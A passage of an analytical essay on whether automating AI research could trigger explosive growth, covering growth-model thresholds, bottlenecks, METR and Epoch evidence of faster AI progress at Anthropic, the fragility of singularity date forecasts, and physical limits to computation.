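Suppose that each doubling of the artificial workforce eventually makes software 0.7 doublings more efficient. With this loop alone, the first doubling leads to 0.7 more, then 0.49, then 0.34, and all the rounds after the first doubling total only 2.3 doublings. Now suppose that each doubling of the workforce also improves chip performance through better design, but by only 0.4 doublings. The size of the workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so the doublings from the two loops add up. With both loops running, the first doubling leads to 1.1 more, then 1.21, then 1.33, and each round is larger than the last.

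*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In the model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

A simplified version shows where their condition comes from. The artificial workforce is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and spending on computers, which is a fixed share of output. If AI does a share f of the work in a field of research, doubling the artificial workforce raises research effort there by f doublings. With λ = 1, technology in that field eventually improves by f/β doublings. In production, the same doubling raises output directly by f doublings, so the divisor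 is 1. General research covers everything other than software and chips, and its gains also raise output. Adding up all the ways in which one doubling of the workforce leads to more gives the condition for an explosion:

f(production) + f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) + f(general)/β(general) > 1

Davidson and colleagues find that surprisingly little automation is enough:

| Where AI does part of the work | Share needed for explosive growth |
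|---|---|
| Production and all research | about 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% is borderline |

Familiar values of β nearly reproduce these thresholds. If β is 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research, full automation would add 1, 5 and about 0.3 to the sum, respectively, and production would add another 1. The total is 7.3, so automating a uniform share of just under 14% brings the sum to 1. The threshold is 1/6 for software and chips together, and 1/5 for chips alone.

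The thresholds are low mainly because each doubling of chip research effort has produced about five doublings of chip density. Trammell and Korinek point out that this figure assumes the chip industry did not benefit from progress in other industries. If that progress accounted for much of the improvement, the return to chip research itself would be lower. At two doublings instead of five, the threshold for software and chips together would rise from 17% to 33%.

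### The singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent AI trends. In a scenario where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this much automation, so the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity will happen.

With the values of β above, software contributes 1 to the sum, chip research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research less than 0.02, for a total of about 1.32. The contributions from outside software make the result less sensitive to the uncertain return to software research, which has to exceed only about 0.68 instead of 1. Most central estimates are above 0.68.

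However, the simple condition assumes that each doubling of the artificial workforce always raises research effort by the same percentage. This holds if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do only 5% of the tasks in chip research, even an unlimited artificial workforce makes that research at most 11% faster. After this step, the loop through chips adds nothing more. The thresholds in the table therefore describe a lasting explosion only if human and artificial work can replace each other fairly easily, or if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

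### How machines restore the population loop

The loop between population and technology weakened once richer families had fewer children. Machines could restore it, because an economy that invests a constant share of its income builds more machines whenever output rises. Trammell and Korinek note that Kremer's population model is the same as one of the models of full automation, with people in place of machines.

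The simplest case is an economy in which robots can do everything workers do. If each robot builds one robot a year, the number of robots doubles yearly, and growth is exponential even if technology never improves. If technology improves and each robot builds one robot in the first year, two in the second and three in the third, one robot becomes 2, then 6, then 24. The growth rate keeps rising, but the number of robots stays finite at every date.

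If machines also contribute to research, this becomes a singularity. Full automation of production already brings the sum in the condition to 1, so any lasting contribution from automated research pushes it above 1. This holds even with the β of 3.1 measured for the US economy, which would be far too high for general research to explode by itself.

Full automation of production might not need a sudden advance in AI. If it is possible to build machines that can do all work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. If such a machine cost 100 times as much as the worker it replaced, and wages grew by 2% a year while its cost stayed the same, it would become competitive after about 230 years. Better AI would make this happen sooner.

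### Forethought's odds for three loops

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration. They assume that AI and robots already do all the relevant work, and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They call the work a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

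| Loop | Return to research (r) | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | around 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% | – |
| AI designs better chips | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| AI and robots build more chips | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip design, they begin with about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which gives an r of about 3 for artificial researchers. They double this to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models. They then reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and lower it somewhat further because experts warn that current chip technology is approaching its limits. The starting figure comes from past progress, but most of the adjustments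 are judgements, so the claim that r is "comfortably above 1" is less certain than it sounds.

The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, which already gives an r of 1. If the extra computing power helps to improve the robots even slightly, r exceeds 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

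The three loops could easily fail together. Both chip loops would weaken if extra computing power didn't make AI more capable, and all three would weaken if greater intelligence didn't speed up research. If the loops were independent, the chance of at least one accelerating by itself would be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. The note's figures are lower, at 75% and 90%, even though they also include cases where the loops are strong enough only in combination.

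The odds are estimates of whether progress would accelerate, and give little indication of how soon. New software can be used almost immediately, but a new chip design adds nothing until a factory makes it, and making more chips requires more factories. The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration are therefore also the slowest to start.

### Weak links

Tasks that AI can't do may hold back the whole economy as well as research. This is the main argument for slower growth, which Aghion, Jones and Jones developed in their model. If every task is essential, growth can stay modest even when most of the economy is automated.

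Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all came into use during that time, and none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The user still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

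*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, discusses the essay's numbers. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would have a limited effect on output. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs.

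These results depend enormously on the elasticity of substitution. If the supply of a share s of the economy's inputs becomes unlimited and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table gives this multiple for several values of s and σ.

| Inputs in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, such as software | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
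| 50%, such as all cognitive labour | 1.19 | 2 | 32 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 10 billion |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The 19% is a good illustration of how weak links work, but it is a poor forecast because it depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2 reproduces it, but the same change would double output at 0.5 and multiply it 32-fold at 0.83. The formula also assumes that people who lose cognitive work add nothing elsewhere, so output would rise further if some of them moved into the tasks that AI can't do.

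Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. The steady 2% growth is strong evidence that a series of important technologies need not raise the growth rate. But people still had to run much of the economy and do most of its research, so this history is weaker evidence about machines that could do every task.

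### Two futures from the same model

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model around these weak links and base it on US data since 1950. A company switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so productivity rises only after the switch, as the machine improves much faster than a worker would. For tasks in the sectors they study, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity.

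By this account, automation has been central to past growth. If private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. When no new tasks are automated, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from better machines.

In the model's projections, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite only when AI takes over the last weak links, around 2060.

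Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because automation may come earlier and weak links may hold growth back less than Jones assumes.

Whether the model gives 2.5% growth or infinite income depends on which part of the past is extended, and the historical estimates are themselves uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks companies automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". The results are also preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 only 19% above what it would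 be without the acceleration. These figures are best treated as examples of how the model behaves, but they do show that weak links can delay an explosion by decades without preventing it.

### How fast automation has to advance

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The ceiling in Tadepalli's model shows how fast that is. If people do a share h of the tasks, the maximum speed-up is

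h^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, this limit quadruples each time h halves, because twice as many people can then work on each remaining task.

Faster automation at a constant pace produces a step up in the growth rate, but not an explosion. If AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises by about 2% a year, roughly the historical growth rate of US income. If the pace rises to 5% and stays there, the limit rises by about 11% a year, but growth does not keep accelerating.

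For an explosion, automation has to keep up with the artificial workforce, which doubles in less and less time. For chip research alone, with β = 0.2, the limit has to rise by more than 0.2 doublings for every doubling of the artificial workforce. This means the share of tasks left to people must halve more than once for every thousandfold increase in that workforce (ten doublings) if σ = 0.5, or for every 76-fold increase if σ = 0.2.

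These speeds are fairly modest, given how quickly an artificial workforce might grow, but AI would have to sustain them indefinitely. Suppose people always do 1% of the tasks in chip research. At σ = 0.5, research can become at most 10,000 times as fast, so growth eventually slows and there is no singularity. The step up could still be very large. With β = 0.2, growth would fall back to its starting rate only after chips had improved by a factor of about 10^20, and physical limits would probably matter before then.

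Automation can also advance faster than the economy builds machines. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, there are then too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so workers and machines become interchangeable for the next task. Growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines, and the tasks that only people can do no longer limit it.

The reply is logically correct, but whether automation will be fast enough is an empirical question, and the evidence is much better for software than for the rest of the economy. Tadepalli's estimate from METR's time horizons suggests that AI is taking over software research tasks quickly enough, but there is no comparable measurement for running a chip factory or a mine.

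### When growth settles at a higher rate

In their review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek find that, across a very wide range of models, growth accelerates dramatically if machines become good enough at production to replace people throughout the economy. The effects of automating research are less certain. By itself, it is more likely to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but it could also lead to a more extreme growth explosion than automating production alone.

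The table summarises the main cases from the review, assuming in each that the automation is complete or nearly so.

| What AI automates | Main assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology improves at a steady rate | Growth rate rises forever, without a singularity |
| Production | Land or other natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Higher constant rate |
| Research | r is below 1 and population grows | Higher constant rate |
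| Research | r is above 1 | Singularity |
| Research | Only so much research can happen in parallel | Higher constant rate |
| Research | Faster innovation reduces the reward for innovating | Could rise or fall |
| Both | Natural resources keep a small fixed share of income | Singularity, unless research feedback is very weak |
| Both | Growth needs natural resources that machines can't replace | Depends on research, as in the rows for research alone |

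The size of the step in the second row depends on the share of income that goes to capital, such as machines. If technology grows at a rate g and capital's share is c, output eventually grows at g/(1 − c). Capital's share is now about a third, so growth is 1.5g. If machines did all the work and 5% of income went to natural resources, c would be 0.95 and growth would be 20g. With g at 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year and stay there.

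If machines also did part of the research, g would start to rise. With natural resources at 5% of income and β at 3.1, machines would need to contribute only about 16% of research for growth to become hyperbolic. A small resource share therefore prevents a singularity only if technology doesn't depend much on machines. An essential resource that nothing can replace is a much stronger constraint. Its share of income rises as everything else becomes plentiful, until output can grow only as fast as people or machines learn to use the resource better.

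For automated research alone, the long-run step up is small at the economy-wide return of about one third. If population grows by 1% a year, technology's growth rate rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. One estimate puts the return at three fifths after removing the effect of hiring less able researchers as research expands. That estimate would be more relevant if developers could copy their best system. With a return of three fifths, the growth rate would be 1.5%.

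The temporary burst could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling every ten months. Even if the burst would fade by itself, it might last long enough for researchers to develop machines that can automate production. A one-off step in research could then start explosive growth in the whole economy.

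Competition could also stop automated research from raising growth. A company profits from an invention only until a rival improves on it, so faster innovation gives the company less time to recover its costs. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which a new technology takes two stages to develop and AI speeds up only one. The speedup makes the other stage less profitable, and growth slows overall.

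### Nordhaus's tests

If capital and AI were already driving the economy towards a singularity, economic statistics should show it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in a 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Trammell and Korinek report the following results:

| Test | What an approaching singularity would look like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Machines replace workers easily, with an elasticity above 1 | Still below 1 |
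| Economic growth | The growth rate rises | No rise |
| Information technology as a share of capital | The share rises very steeply | No such rise |
| Capital's share of income | The share climbs towards 100% | At most a modest rise, which other causes can easily explain |

One of the two reviewers has since extended the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusions. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also show little sign of machines driving an explosion by building more machines.

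The tests are good evidence that an explosion driven by machines in production has not begun. They are much weaker evidence against an explosion that starts in AI research, which could become very fast before it had much effect on national statistics. US spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, in an economy of $29 trillion, so even a sharp acceleration in AI might at first be hard to see in GDP.

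## Whether recent AI progress shows a step or a continuing acceleration

If an acceleration begins inside AI research, it should appear in measurements of AI systems long before it appears in GDP. Several of these measurements show that AI has improved faster since about 2024, but a singularity requires the improvement to keep speeding up. Suppose the doubling time of a capability falls from eight months to four. If it stays there, the growth rate has taken one step up. On the way to a singularity, the doubling time would keep falling, to two months, then one, and so on. A step and a singularity look identical over the first two periods, so it takes at least three well-measured periods to tell them apart.

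### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon has one of the longest records of any measure of AI progress. It is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that AI completes half of the time. In METR's data, as charted by Globaia, the horizon grew from about 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR released new estimates, based on more tasks, that showed faster recent growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which means the doubling time fell from between seven and eight months to between three and four. A trend line that starts in 2023 gives a little over four months, because it includes some of the slower period.

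The doubling time has fallen only once. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) found in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. If the doubling time had kept falling, these models should have been above that trend.

The forum post even predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, but that spending can grow faster than their total computing spending only until it is a large part of it.

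The newest time-horizon measurements can't settle the question, because the best models now complete some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. That 13-fold range equals about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. If the doubling time had suddenly halved to two months, the horizon after half a year would be only 2.8 times as long as on the old trend, which is well within the uncertainty. The problem remained on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

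### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from models that took several benchmarks, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the scale is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful.

The index rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of training computing power, so a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings a year. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth, and faster-than-exponential growth would curve upwards.

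Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A later Epoch AI analysis found that since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

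This looks like a step in the growth rate. A new technique made progress faster, and the faster pace then held. The size of the step is uncertain because the scores from before 2023 are unreliable. It may also be smaller outside programming and mathematics, since Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have sped up as much at tasks where answers are harder to check.

The latest score is higher than the straight line predicts. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, a rise of 14 points a year would have given about 167 or 168. The difference equals almost half a year of progress at that pace. But a single model's score is uncertain by a few points (the 90% range for OpenAI's o1-mini is 133 to 138), and one high score could be a jump rather than the start of a steeper line.

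### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and had access to unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Those scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

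METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The estimate is less certain than its interval implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, part of its faster progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been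 unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details could help competitors go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

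Anthropic's own public estimate, in a report from August 2026, had been lower: AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. For the question of a singularity, whether the factor is higher still a year later matters far more than whether it is 1.9 or 2.1.

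### A jump, a faster pace or a loop

A year of scores isn't enough to tell which kind of acceleration this is. The table compares three possibilities that all start from a rate of 15 points a year and gain 29 points in the first year.

| What happened | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 | 15 |
| A new, constant pace | 29 | 29 |
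| A pace that keeps rising steadily, from 15 to 43 points a year in the first year | 29 | 57 |

A jump could come from a single larger model. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its earlier Opus class. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models continued to improve too quickly after Mythos to fit that pattern.

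A smaller jump is still possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In an analysis summarised by Globaia, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman argue that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a self-feeding loop does. They expect superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027 if one larger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

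Estimates of the speed-up have risen, which is weak evidence that progress is still accelerating. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, a later model, gave 1.7, and METR's report, which included newer unreleased models, gave 1.9. But all three estimates use overlapping data, and METR's interval alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase could easily be noise.

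It is therefore fairly likely that progress has been faster since October 2025, at least at Anthropic, but there is little evidence so far that it is still speeding up. The next year should be more informative. If the current pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If there is a self-feeding loop, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect four to five years' worth.

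### Signs from the companies' own research

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. It divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated AI's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). At level 4, Claude "leads", which means that it takes a general request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share of work at this level in 2026 was:

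| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

The share rose 12-fold in the two months to May, then little more than doubled in three months. Its growth rate fell, as expected for a share that can't exceed 100%. No work was fully automated, so people could still slow every part of the process. Claude itself made the ratings, which exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time, compared with 35% exact agreement between two staff members.

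Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In October, users of its best unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

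The eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic engineer merges is firmer, but it is hard to convert into research speed. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that faster coding alone could raise code output only so far if other work were a strict bottleneck. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time on other work and each change still needed as much of it, even instant coding would only double their output. Either AI sped up the other work too, or each piece of code now needs less of it, perhaps because code is quicker to write and engineers try out more ideas that lead nowhere.

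Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and he urged AI companies to slow their pace. The Random Archivist's *2027* collects similar statements from other companies. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill". In November, OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement capability. These statements are evidence that a feedback loop exists, but not of how quickly it is getting stronger.

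The technology writer Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI can complete are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. On this reading, AI has become much more useful to researchers without the runaway growth that benchmarks seem to show.

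Amodei and Naam could both be right about the companies they describe, since Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Naam's measure is more relevant to a feedback loop, because better benchmark scores speed up research only if they carry over to real work. But four months at one company is too short to establish a trend. Self-sustaining acceleration would require AI progress to keep speeding up without more people and computers, and neither METR's benchmark trend nor OpenAI's task data shows whether it would.

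Revenue is the one series here whose growth rate has clearly risen more than once. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to five and then four, as it would in hyperbolic growth. However, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, total growth approaches tenfold a year and then levels off, unless Anthropic's own growth speeds up. A small, fast-growing part of the world economy could have produced the apparent hyperbola after 1700 in the same way.

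### Why fitted curves give unreliable dates

Each of these series can produce a date for the singularity if one assumes that its acceleration will continue. Take the pace of 15 points a year that began in April 2024 and lasted 18 months, or about 22 points. Now suppose that AI speeds up by a factor f every 22 points. The next phase lasts 1.5/f years, the one after that 1.5/f², and so on. Counting from October 2025, the score becomes infinite after

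1.5/(f − 1) years

The table applies this to some of METR's estimates.

| Speed-up since October 2025 (f) | Where the figure comes from | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of the alternative analyses | October 2040 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | July 2029 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate for Anthropic | June 2027 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | August 2026 |

The last date has already passed. If each phase instead lasted 18 months regardless of how fast AI was improving, the score would never become infinite for any of these values. The dates come almost entirely from assuming that a change observed once will repeat on a particular schedule.

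The same problem affects AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of the forecasts behind it let METR's time horizon grow faster than exponentially. There is a reasonable argument for this. An AI system that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and for AI to reach that point, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. The system's abilities would still be finite, so the infinite horizon would be what Ord calls a coordinate singularity.

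But the date depends on how much, if at all, each doubling time is shorter than the last, which nobody can measure yet. Suppose the horizon first doubles in four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon is eight times as long after a year and never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon is nine times as long after a year and becomes infinite after 6 years and 8 months. If each takes 10% less time, it is about ten times as long after a year and becomes infinite after 3 years and 4 months. METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish eightfold growth from tenfold.

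AI 2027's creators accept much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that forecasting from the time horizon has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They add that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

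The forecast dates have moved by years as the model and the data changed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the estimated doubling time was shorter and partly because he judged that AI would need to handle one-year tasks instead of three-year ones.

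Forecasters changed their dates again after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. All six contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

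That forecast doesn't require a continuing acceleration. One of their simpler methods keeps the recent pace constant and still gives 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 if it is made to match a 1.7-times speed-up in November, and a later date if it must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the assumed acceleration can shift the predicted dates by a lot.

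Fitting a hyperbola directly to AI data is no more reliable. Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), tried this with five series: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), the amount of text a dollar buys from AI models, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Only the paper count followed a hyperbola, while the others were closer to straight lines. Pedersen concludes that people's reaction to AI is accelerating rather than AI itself, and acknowledges that the data are sparse and that the whole result depends on one series.

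Von Foerster's prediction of a Friday in November 2026 showed that naming an exact day doesn't make a forecast more credible. But the four straight lines are also poor evidence that AI progress is steady. Test scores and the share of code can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't follow a hyperbola to infinity however fast AI improved.

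## Physical limits and how far a finite explosion could go

No physical quantity can follow a hyperbola to infinity, because each doubling has to happen in less time than the one before and needs more energy, matter or information. But physical limits still allow enormous finite increases, and a quantity can grow hyperbolically through many doublings before a limit slows it.

### Why no physical quantity can follow a hyperbola to its end

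In Solomonoff's example, computer speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 year, then after 6 months, and so on. The 56th doubling would have to happen in less time than light takes to cross a metre. No signal travels faster than light, so a computer a metre long couldn't send a message from one end to the other in that time, let alone design and install an improvement.

The speed of light also rules out endless exponential growth. A civilisation that spreads through space at nearly that speed for t years reaches a volume proportional to t³. Once it makes the best possible use of every region it has reached, it can grow only by reaching new ones. After 1,000 years the next doubling of its volume takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000.

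Energy limits the speed of computing. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/(πħ) logical operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, 2000). Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same limit to the whole universe and finds that it can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began. A count that started at one would pass that number after 399 doublings, and in Solomonoff's series those doublings take less than four years in total.

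Limits on hardware don't automatically rule out an infinity in the equations, however, because software might keep getting more out of the same machines. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* works out what else is necessary. It assumes that capability I rises no faster than

Φ(I) · φ(t)

where φ is the rate at which the hardware can process information. Power, cooling, memory and data links all cap this rate. Φ measures how much improvement a system of capability I gets out of each unit of processing. The paper proves that capability stays finite at every date if φ has a ceiling and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. With φ fixed at 1 and a starting capability of 1, Φ = I gives exponential growth. But Φ = I² gives 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1 on the same fixed supply of power.

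The theorem therefore depends on an assumption about software, and finite memory is a reason to accept it. A machine with M bits of memory can hold at most 2^M programs, and one of them must be the best at any given test. On fixed hardware, improvement must stop when the machine reaches that program, if not before. The only exception is a scale that assigns perfection an infinite value, as in Ord's coordinate singularities.

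### How far present hardware is from the limits

Erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a limit identified by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that each calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule could power at most 3 × 10^19 calculations. Chips performed about 10^13 per joule in early 2025, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. They expect current chip technology to provide about 200-fold of this.

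A factor of three million is about 22 doublings. Chips would take 43 years to reach the limit if they kept doubling every two years, but less than four if each doubling took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series.

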